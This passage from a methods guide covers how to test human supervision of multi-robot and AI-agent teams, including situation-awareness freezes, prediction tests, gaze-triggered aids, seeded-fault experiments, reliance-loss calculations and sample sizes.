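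The best-known way to measure situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The tester freezes a simulation, hides the displays, asks questions and compares the answers with what was happening in the simulation. *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (2026) applied SAGAT to people working beside a robot. At three points, the researchers blanked the headset display, paused the robot and asked six questions. Three were about the surroundings and three were about the robot, such as whether it was getting closer and which part of the room it would enter next.

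*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 reviews covering at least 477 studies. SAGAT detected a difference that researchers expected in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that followed the intended procedure. The rate was 64% for a leading method in which operators answer questions while the task runs. That method also worsened performance or workload in 6 of 15 studies, compared with none of 11 for SAGAT. The evidence favouring SAGAT comes from reviews by Endsley, who developed it, although many other researchers ran the underlying studies.

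Moens and colleagues recommend a demanding procedure. Participants first complete three to five training trials. The first freeze comes at least three minutes into a run, and later ones follow at random intervals of three to six minutes. Each run needs at least two or three freezes, with 10 to 15 questions per freeze, and no freeze should last more than two minutes. The questions should cover perception, comprehension and projection, as they did in the experiments with drone collectives.

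With several agents, the tester should ask the same questions about each one, so that the questions do not reveal which agent has a problem. *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025) asked 66 people one question at each level about each of two ground robots, five times per trial, and added up the answers for a maximum score of 30. But this total can hide neglect of one robot. Someone who knows everything about one robot and nothing about the other scores 15, the same as someone who knows half the answers about both. Moens and colleagues advise against combining scores across levels or freezes, and it makes sense to keep each agent's scores separate too.

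A tester can also compare answers with actions. *Will You Be Aware?* (2025) studied people who performed resuscitation while incidents happened around them. It rated their awareness as good only if they noticed the incident, understood it and gave a sensible decision that matched what they had done.

Asking people to rate their own awareness is easier but much less informative. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) gives the formula for the most common questionnaire, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique:

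score = understanding − (demand on attention − supply of attention)

If an operator rates demand six points lower because the task felt easier, the awareness score rises by six points, even if the operator knows no more than before. Moens and colleagues report that such ratings mostly reflect confidence and workload, and that people tend to rate their awareness higher after a success.

### Predictions that test the mental model

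Awareness questions cover the current situation. To test the operator's mental model, the tester can show a new situation and ask what the agent will do. *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) used a simple version, in which people saw an agent on a grid and predicted which way it would move next.

Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, developed a fuller procedure with 1,250 people and 25 algorithms for ranking social media posts. Participants first looked at a feed ranked by one algorithm. They then practised predicting which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher, with feedback after each answer, and finally made predictions without feedback. They were right 85% of the time when the algorithm followed a single familiar idea and applied it much as a person would, and 54%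 of the time otherwise, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers also asked participants to describe how the algorithm worked. About 8% predicted at least 80% of the rankings correctly but gave a description that matched the algorithm poorly or not at all. Two people predicted the rankings almost perfectly by ranking posts of certain ages lower, although the algorithm counted words such as "I" and "me".

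Similarly, an operator could predict a robot's behavior correctly for the wrong reason. Suppose a robot slows down near people, but the operator thinks it slows down at doorways. If people usually stand in doorways, most of the operator's predictions will be correct. The test should therefore include an empty doorway and a person in an open corridor, and ask operators to explain their predictions in one sentence.

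Popowski and colleagues kept each algorithm unchanged, so a tester should repeat the test after each update. They also caution that predicting errors may require different knowledge from predicting ordinary behaviour, so the test should include situations in which the agents fail. Asking people for their opinions cannot replace this test. In the 2025 study by Boggess and colleagues, people showed little preference for the more helpful plan summaries, even after learning their scores.

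### Workload ratings

The most widely used workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index. After a task, people rate its mental, physical and time demands, their effort, their frustration and how well they did. These ratings can't show when the work became too much, so Navia and colleagues also asked for a single rating from 1 to 7 every two minutes. Both measures were higher with 12 aircraft to manage than with six.

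Pupils also widened with heavier traffic, but only from 3.41 to 3.44 millimetres on average, in a windowless room with constant light. In an ordinary control room, changes in lighting could easily hide such a small effect.

### Attune: asking operators why they looked

Zhou and colleagues built Attune, a tool that prompts operators to explain their own gaze. Twelve novices watched eight minutes of video of two household robots working in a kitchen, a living room or a hallway. Each robot had a ceiling, a head and a gripper camera, for six views in all. Afterwards, the software selected gaze shifts from the last five minutes, which were freshest in the participants' memories.

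For each selected shift, participants could replay the seconds around it with their gaze drawn on the screen. They explained why they left one view and why they went to the other, and rated how clearly they remembered the shift. After each person had explained five to eight shifts, a language model looked for patterns, which the person corrected or confirmed. A second model then used the patterns to propose explanations for five more shifts, which the person also checked.

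The researchers also calculated how strongly each robot activity attracted looks from the other robot:

attraction = activity's share of gaze shifts / activity's share of the time

If gripping took up 10% of the time and drew 20% of the shifts, its score would be 2. Fine movements and purposeful actions scored above 1, while driving and standing idle scored below 1. One participant got bored when a robot was stuck and paid attention again when it seemed to find a new object. This should concern designers, because the robot that most needs help may be the least interesting to watch.

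People who watched the same kind of scene were drawn to similar actions (agreement of 0.54 to 0.70, where 1 is perfect), but agreement across all 12 people was only 0.24. These differences may not reflect lasting habits, because each person saw a different pair of videos and the researchers asked everyone to talk to the robots, which some did constantly and others rarely.

Participants rated the summaries of their attention as helpful, with an average of 5.9 out of 7. The explanations may still be wrong, because people who know how a clip ends can invent a plausible reason for where they looked. One participant could not tell whether the replay helped with remembering or "makes me fake remember". A model's suggestion could make this worse if the person no longer remembers enough to reject it. The researchers did not measure how accurate the suggestions were.

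Participants watched recorded videos, so they could not intervene, and the study does not show that changing a robot's behaviour would improve supervision. Attune's explanations are therefore best used to generate ideas to test, such as whether a stuck robot should move its arm to attract attention.

### An aid that responds to gaze

An eye tracker can also trigger help during the task. In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) tested this with 25 students, most of them in military training. Each student protected a simulated convoy with three uncrewed aircraft. If the student did not look at the relevant part of the main map within three seconds of an important change, such as the loss of an aircraft, the aid displayed a message, changed a colour or flashed a red box.

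Each student completed one mission with the aid and one without, in varying order, and left the controls twice per mission to do another task. The score combined the convoy's remaining health (50%), mission time (35%) and reports of late air strikes (15%). Scores were higher with the aid (p = 0.013), but only among students whose first mission was without it. Students who started with the aid scored about the same both times.

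Practice could explain this pattern. If practice and the aid each add 5 points, students who get the aid second improve by 10, while those who get it first score the same on both missions. The results would also fit if practice alone added nothing and the aid helped only people who already knew the task. Jei and colleagues recommend testing separate groups to settle the question.

The gaze data do not explain the improvement either. Students typically looked at the convoy's health bar for 13 seconds with the aid and 19 seconds without it. That may be a result of better performance, because a healthy convoy needs less checking. Only two of the 16 gaze comparisons were significant, and about one would be expected by chance. The researchers did not report the time to first look, the most direct measure of whether the cues shifted students' attention.

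The aid did not significantly shorten the time students took to decide after an interruption. The researchers report that 88% of students did not notice the cues, and suggest that unnoticed information may have influenced them. A simpler explanation is that students read the messages but took them for an ordinary part of the display, since several described acting on them. Asking students what had just happened to the aircraft would have helped distinguish these explanations.

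### Two minimal sets of measures

For a small laboratory study with four robots and 20-minute runs, a tester could use the following:

- **One shared clock** for the eye tracker, the interface log and the robots' states, with a record of each robot's software version.
- **Three gaze measures for each robot:** time to first look after an event, dwell time and switches.
- **Three random freezes**, with one question at each level of awareness about each robot. That makes 12 questions, so people have about 10 seconds for each if the freeze is to stay within two minutes.
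- **A prediction test** before the first run and after the last, with a reason for each answer.
- **The NASA questionnaire** after each run.

The tester should not schedule a freeze between a fault and the operator's response, because the questions could prompt the operator to look. If there are many faults, the tester can time responses in some runs and ask questions in others.

A deployed system without eye tracking should log when each alert appears, when the operator opens that agent's view and what the operator does next. For software agents, it should also log which evidence the operator opens before approving a result. These logs don't prove that the operator read anything, so the system can occasionally ask a single question at a quiet moment, such as "What will robot 3 do next?", and check the answer against what the robot does next. It should also log when operators postpone a question,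 because answers from quiet moments may overstate how much they know when they are busy.

One workload rating at the end of each shift is probably enough. After an update, operators can take a 10-question prediction test based on recorded situations, away from the controls.

Operators also need to know who can see these records. Zhou and colleagues warn that employers could use gaze data for workplace surveillance, and recommend stating its permitted uses, limiting access and deleting the data after the calibration session. Similar limits make sense for logs and test answers, particularly if the designer wants operators to admit what they don't know.

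## Test whether attention moved to the right place

Gaze records and questions can show that an operator looked at robot C and understood its problem, but not that robot C was the right one to look at. An aid that draws attention to one robot takes attention away from the others, so a test has to measure both the benefit of attending to that robot and the harm from attending less to the rest.

### What counts as an appropriate shift

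Attention has moved to the right place if it most reduces expected loss there and arrives in time for the operator to act. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly defines the value of information as how much a signal could reduce expected loss if a person used it as well as possible.

Looking at a robot is useful only if what the operator sees could change what they do next. Suppose an operator can restart any robot without looking at it first. Restarting a working robot loses 20 seconds of robot time, restarting a stuck one fixes it and loses no time, and leaving a stuck one alone loses 100 seconds. The operator can either act without looking, choosing the action with the smaller expected loss, or look first and avoid that loss.

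| Robot | Chance it is stuck | Loss if left alone | Loss if restarted | Value of a look | Value of a look if a stuck robot loses only 20 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 5 s | 19 s | 5 s | 1 s |
| B | 20% | 20 s | 16 s | 16 s | 4 s |
| C | 60% | 60 s | 8 s | 8 s | 8 s |

Robot C is the most likely to be stuck, but the operator should look at B first and can restart C without checking it. If a stuck robot lost only 20 seconds, the operator should look at C first. Multiplying the time lost to a missed fault by five changes the best place to look, even though each robot's chance of being stuck stays the same. The full calculation would also subtract what the other robots lose while the operator looks.

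Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, found the same dependence on how errors are weighted in medical data. They combined a model's readings of chest X-rays with those of five radiologists. When all errors counted equally, a radiologist's opinion tended to improve the decision more in cases where it improved the model's prediction more. That link disappeared when a false alarm counted five times as much as a miss. In 97% of the tenth of cases where a radiologist disagreed most with the model, the radiologist's opinion had no estimated value because it would not have changed the decision.

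The researchers then simulated having a radiologist review only 10% of the cases. When all errors were weighted equally, choosing the cases where a review would most improve the decision gained nearly twice as much as choosing those where the radiologist would add the most information. An aid that sends operators to the agents they know most about could waste their time in the same way.

The operator has to notice a problem early enough to understand it and respond. If a robot will reach a staircase in 15 seconds, and the operator needs 5 seconds to understand the problem and 4 to send a command, the operator has to start looking within 6 seconds.

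Testers should judge a shift in attention by what the operator could have known at the time. Checking B is the right choice even though the operator will find it working four times out of five.

### Three benchmarks

The tester can compute a schedule of which agent the operator should help at each moment, then count how often the operator chose that agent. *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) includes this count in a group of measures called attention-allocation efficiency. The group also covers how long operators take to choose the next robot, how long robots wait because the operator has lost track of them, and how aware the operator is of the whole team.

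In a 12-person study, operators chose the "right" robot less often as the team grew from two robots to eight. The average time they spent on each interaction barely changed, so a tester who recorded only that would have missed the problem. However, random choices would probably also match the schedule less often in a larger team, so the tester should correct for chance. In the RESCU test of attention aids, random choices would have matched the schedule 30% of the time. Operators matched it 50% of the time unaided and 60% with highlighting. On a scale where 0 is random choice and 100 is perfect agreement, those results become 29 and 43.

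Closer agreement did not significantly raise the operators' scores in that test, so a tester should also calculate how much each departure from the schedule lowered the score. Choosing the second-best robot, for example, may barely lower it.

**The expected value of looking.** The SEEV model, which Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) explain in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, predicts how people divide their gaze among the parts of a display:

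attraction of an area = salience − effort + expectancy + value

Each term has its own weight. Salience is how much the area stands out, and effort is how far the eyes or head have to move to reach it. Expectancy is how often something changes there. Value is the importance of a task multiplied by how relevant the area is to it. In earlier studies of small-aircraft pilots, the model explained more than 90% of the variation in how long they looked at each area.

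A tester can turn this prediction into a benchmark by removing salience and effort from it, because operators should not look at a robot just because its icon is bright or ignore it just because its window is far away. Both factors still affect where people look. *Expectancy or Salience?*, a replication of classic experiments with dials, found that people's looking matched the dials' rates of change more closely when the fastest dials were in the centre than when they were at the edges. If operators neglect a robot whose window is in a corner, moving the window may help more than adding an alarm.

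Operators can match this benchmark well and still miss what matters. Grundgeiger, Hohm and colleagues (2021), in *The Validity of the SEEV Model as a Process Measure*, recorded the gaze of 61 anaesthetists putting a simulated patient to sleep. Their looking times fitted the benchmark well overall (correlation 0.78). While they inserted the breathing tube, the patient's heart rate fell from 74 to 51 beats a minute, but only 13 noticed. The anaesthetists spent over 90% of that phase looking at the patient and less than 1% looking at the monitoring equipment, roughly as the benchmark predicted.

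People whose gaze matched the benchmark more closely also tended to be more aware of the situation, but the correlations were weak (about 0.26 to 0.29). Total looking time doesn't show whether someone looked at the right moment. An operator could give each of four robots the recommended share of a 20-minute mission and still be looking elsewhere whenever one of them failed.

A **seeded fault** is one the tester places deliberately, so the tester knows when and where it occurs, how much harm it does, and what the operator should do about it and by when. Seeded faults are therefore the best main benchmark for an aid, provided they resemble real ones. The other two benchmarks are more useful between faults, when the operator still has to decide which agent to check.

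### An experiment with and without the aid

A fair test needs three kinds of event, because an aid can affect each one differently:

| Event | With the aid | What to find out |
|---|---|---|
| A fault the aid detects | The aid flags the faulty agent | Does the operator deal with it sooner? |
| A fault the aid misses | No flag | Does the operator still check agents without a flag? |
| A healthy agent that the aid mistakes for a faulty one | A false flag | Does the operator intervene needlessly? |

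The condition without the aid should contain the same kinds of events but no flags. The tester can then compare how operators handle, with and without the aid, the faults that it misses.

No participant should see the same fault twice, so the tester needs two equally difficult sets of faults. Half the participants get set 1 with the aid and set 2 without it, and the other half get the reverse. The faults a real aid misses may be unusual ones that people also find harder to spot. To measure the effect of the aid's flags, the tester can therefore withhold them from a random selection of ordinary faults.

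Some faults in the test should overlap. If the aid flags robot C while robot A develops a fault the aid can't detect, the operator has to deal with C without losing track of A. A test that introduces one fault at a time can't show whether operators neglect A while they deal with C.

The tester needs at least four measures:

- **Time to look**, as an average, covers only the faults that operators looked at and hides the ones they never found. The tester should therefore also report the share they looked at before the deadline.
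- **Correct intervention** means the right action on the right agent before harm follows.
- **Needless intervention** is an action on an agent that would have done as well or better without it. The tester should count separately those that follow a false flag.
- **Neglect of other agents** is how much longer the remaining agents wait or run badly while the operator deals with the flagged one. If the aid gets robot C moving 20 seconds sooner but makes robots A and B each wait 15 seconds longer, the team loses 10 seconds overall.

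#### Changing the agents halfway through

An aid that works well at first may misdirect operators' attention after the agents change. To test this, the tester can update the agents halfway through a session so that one kind of fault becomes rare and a new kind appears, while the aid still checks only for the old kind. If operators take longer to find the new faults with the aid than without it, they are probably still waiting for its flags.

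Evaluators should report results separately for the period before the update, the first few faults after it, and the rest of the session. An average over everything after the update could hide a short but dangerous period of relearning.

People can't unlearn the new behaviour, so each person should experience the update only once. The tester can use four groups, with or without the aid and with or without the update. The groups without an update show how much performance changes through practice or tiredness alone.

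### More faults caught, more harm done

Suppose a test contains 40 seeded faults, of which the aid flags 30. With invented numbers, the results might be:

| | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Caught, of the 30 the aid can flag | 18 | 27 |
| Caught, of the 10 it can't | 6 | 3 |
| Total caught | 24 | 30 |
| Loss if every missed fault costs 1 | 16 | 10 |
| Loss if a missed unflagged fault costs 5 | 12 + (4 × 5) = 32 | 3 + (7 × 5) = 38 |

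With the aid, operators catch 30 faults instead of 24, but they miss three more of the faults that it doesn't flag. If missing one of those causes five times as much loss as missing a flagged fault, the total loss rises from 32 to 38.

Operators with the aid catch nine more flagged faults and three fewer unflagged ones. The aid therefore reduces the total loss only if missing an unflagged fault causes less than three times the loss of missing a flagged one.

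The result also depends on how common each kind of fault is. In the test, the aid flags 75% of faults. If it flagged 90% of faults in real use and operators caught the same share of each kind, 100 faults would cause a loss of 56 without the aid and 44 with it. With these loss values, the aid reduces the total loss once it flags more than five-sixths of all faults. A tester who includes extra unflagged faults to measure them better has to adjust the results to the mix that operators will face.

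False flags can also cancel the benefit. If each missed fault counts as a loss of 1 unit, the aid prevents a loss of 6 units. Twelve needless interventions, each with a loss of half a unit, would offset that entire gain.

Research on pilots suggests that a useful aid can draw attention away from what it leaves out. Wickens and colleagues pooled data from flight-simulator experiments, some of which used a display that draws the planned route as a path in three dimensions. Pilots missed 55% of surprising events outside the window with this display and 33% without it. The display guided the aircraft and did not flag faults, so this is only indirect evidence about alarms.

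Other overall scores can hide a similar problem. In the 12-person robot study, counting only the objects collected would hide the fact that larger teams lost more robots. It would also understate the work those teams did, because they fetched more objects from deep inside the maze, and each counted the same as one beside the exit.

Operators' opinions can't replace measurements of losses. Crandall and colleagues found that most people liked the highlighted recommendations best, but participants did not score significantly higher with them. Confidence can also mislead. People checking a web agent's answers, for example, became more confident in the wrong answers they had accepted.

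### Poor information or poor use of it

If operators catch only three of ten unflagged faults, the display may contain too little information to find the others, or operators may not be using the information it contains. If even an ideal reader of the display could find only four, the designer should improve the sensors or show more of their data. If an ideal reader could find nine, the designer should look at the layout, the training and the operator's workload.

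Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, provide a way to make this comparison when a person forms a judgement, receives advice and then decides which to follow. They calculate four scores:

- The **baseline** is the better of two fixed policies, always following the advice or always following one's own judgement.
- The **benchmark** is the best score possible for someone who uses all the available information to decide which to follow in each case.
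- The **benchmark at the same reliance** is the best possible score for someone who follows the advice as often as the real person did, but in the most suitable cases.
- The **actual score** is what the person achieved.

From these they calculate two kinds of loss:

reliance loss = (benchmark − benchmark at the same reliance) / (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (benchmark at the same reliance − actual score) / (benchmark − baseline)

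Reliance loss comes from following the advice too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

Suppose an operator and an aid disagree about whether a robot needs help in 100 cases, so exactly one is right each time. Half the cases are in clear air, where the aid is right 90% of the time. The other half are in fog, where it is right 30% of the time. Always following the aid gives 45 + 15 = 60 correct decisions, which is the baseline. Following the aid in clear air and the operator's own judgment in fog gives 45 + 35 = 80, which is the benchmark.

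Now suppose the operator follows the aid 60 times, 40 in clear air and 20 in fog, but can't tell good advice from bad within either group. The operator will then make 64 correct decisions on average. An operator who also followed the aid 60 times, but in all 50 clear-air cases and only 10 of the fog cases, would average 76.

| | Calculation | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance loss | (80 − 76) / (80 − 60) | 20% |
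| Discrimination loss | (76 − 64) / (80 − 60) | 60% |
| Gain achieved | (64 − 60) / (80 − 60) | 20% |

A note that the aid is unreliable in fog would probably help this operator more than an instruction to trust the aid less, which would solve only a small part of the problem.

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with advice from an AI system. The original researchers suspected that explanations had failed to help because they made people rely on the system too much. People did over-rely on it, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions.

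The reanalysis of another experiment, on detecting fake hotel reviews, showed that the AI system was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from considering their judgements. A tester should calculate the baseline and benchmark from pilot data before the main experiment. If they are almost equal, the task can't show whether an aid helps people choose when to follow it.

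The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different, because a model can memorise the cases and appear to predict the right choice perfectly. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper limit from the observed cases and a lower limit by grouping similar cases and checking the results on cases the model has not seen.

Their later work drops the requirement that people choose between two recommendations. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, measure how much information a person's decisions leave unused:

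unused value = best score from the decisions and the display − best score from the decisions alone

If operators already use everything on the display, their decisions will reflect it, and the unused value will be close to zero. A large value means they have missed something useful on the display. The tester could calculate this value separately for each agent to find out which agents' information operators overlook.

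The researchers applied their method to data from 5,524 people who judged whether videos were fake. The AI system's predictions contained about 65% of the information's possible value, and people's unaided decisions contained about 15%. When people could see the predictions, their decisions still contained only 30%, so they left much of the system's information unused. Giving them more predictions of the same kind would not have solved this.

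Showing people what they are missing may help. In an experiment with house prices, highlighting where an AI system had useful information that people lacked reduced their errors by 6.9 percentage points. An ordinary explanation reduced them by 5.9 points, and the system's prediction alone by 6.0. The researchers had given the system information that participants could not interpret, so the benefit may be smaller in practice. For an operator, this might mean highlighting a motor temperature that the camera can't show.

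### How many people and how many faults

The number of unflagged faults usually determines how large the experiment has to be, because there are fewer of them than flagged faults. In the example with 40 faults, operators caught six of ten unflagged faults without the aid and three of ten with it. If those were all the data, a difference that large could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37).

A tester needs about 42 unflagged faults in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 30% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall from 60% to 50% takes about 390. These figures assume independent results, but one person's results tend to resemble each other. If each person meets five unflagged faults and their results have a correlation of 0.2, the tester needs 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8 times as many. For the larger fall, that means about 76 faults, or 16 people, in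 each group.

Fewer people may be enough if everyone works both with and without the aid, because each person's results with it can then be compared with their results without it. No single sample size is right for every experiment. The 61 anaesthetists were enough to detect only a large effect of experience, while the house-price experiment used 421 people and a statistical model that allowed for differences between them. The safest approach is to simulate the planned experiment many times, using pilot data, and check how often the analysis detects an effect of the size that matters.

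Improvement from **practice** can be mistaken for a benefit of the aid. In RESCU, Crandall and colleagues gave each participant a full practice mission, then another with each new interface before the test mission. Varying the order of the conditions also helps, but someone who starts with the aid may learn from it where to look, or may come to depend on it and do worse without it. The tester can check for both effects by comparing only the first sessions, when nobody has yet used the other version.

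Rare faults are harder to study because testing makes them less surprising. In the flight-simulator data that Wickens and colleagues pooled, pilots missed 48% of unexpected events that were the first or only one in an experiment, and 29% of later ones. For events outside the window, the figures were 50% and 23%. The comparison is imperfect because more of the studies with a first surprise used the three-dimensional route display. Still, an operator who has seen ten seeded faults in an hour is probably watching for another, and may do much better than one who has seen none for a month.

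Each person can be truly surprised only once, so a tester who wants to measure the response to a surprise could leave the first fault of the session unflagged and analyse it separately. Detecting the fall from 60% to 30% would then take about 42 people in each group, because each person contributes only one result.

A model can help narrow the designs before such an expensive test. Wickens and colleagues extended SEEV to predict how often people would miss an event by simulating where they were looking when it happened. The extended model's predictions were within 14 percentage points of the pooled miss rates in all six conditions they compared. Its predictions are too rough to justify approving a design, but they could identify a layout on which operators are likely to miss a stopped robot.

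After deployment, the tester can seed normal work with harmless faults, such as a simulated warning that disappears as soon as the operator opens it or a real problem arises. One fault a week for each of 20 operators would be fairly rare and still provide 80 results in four weeks.
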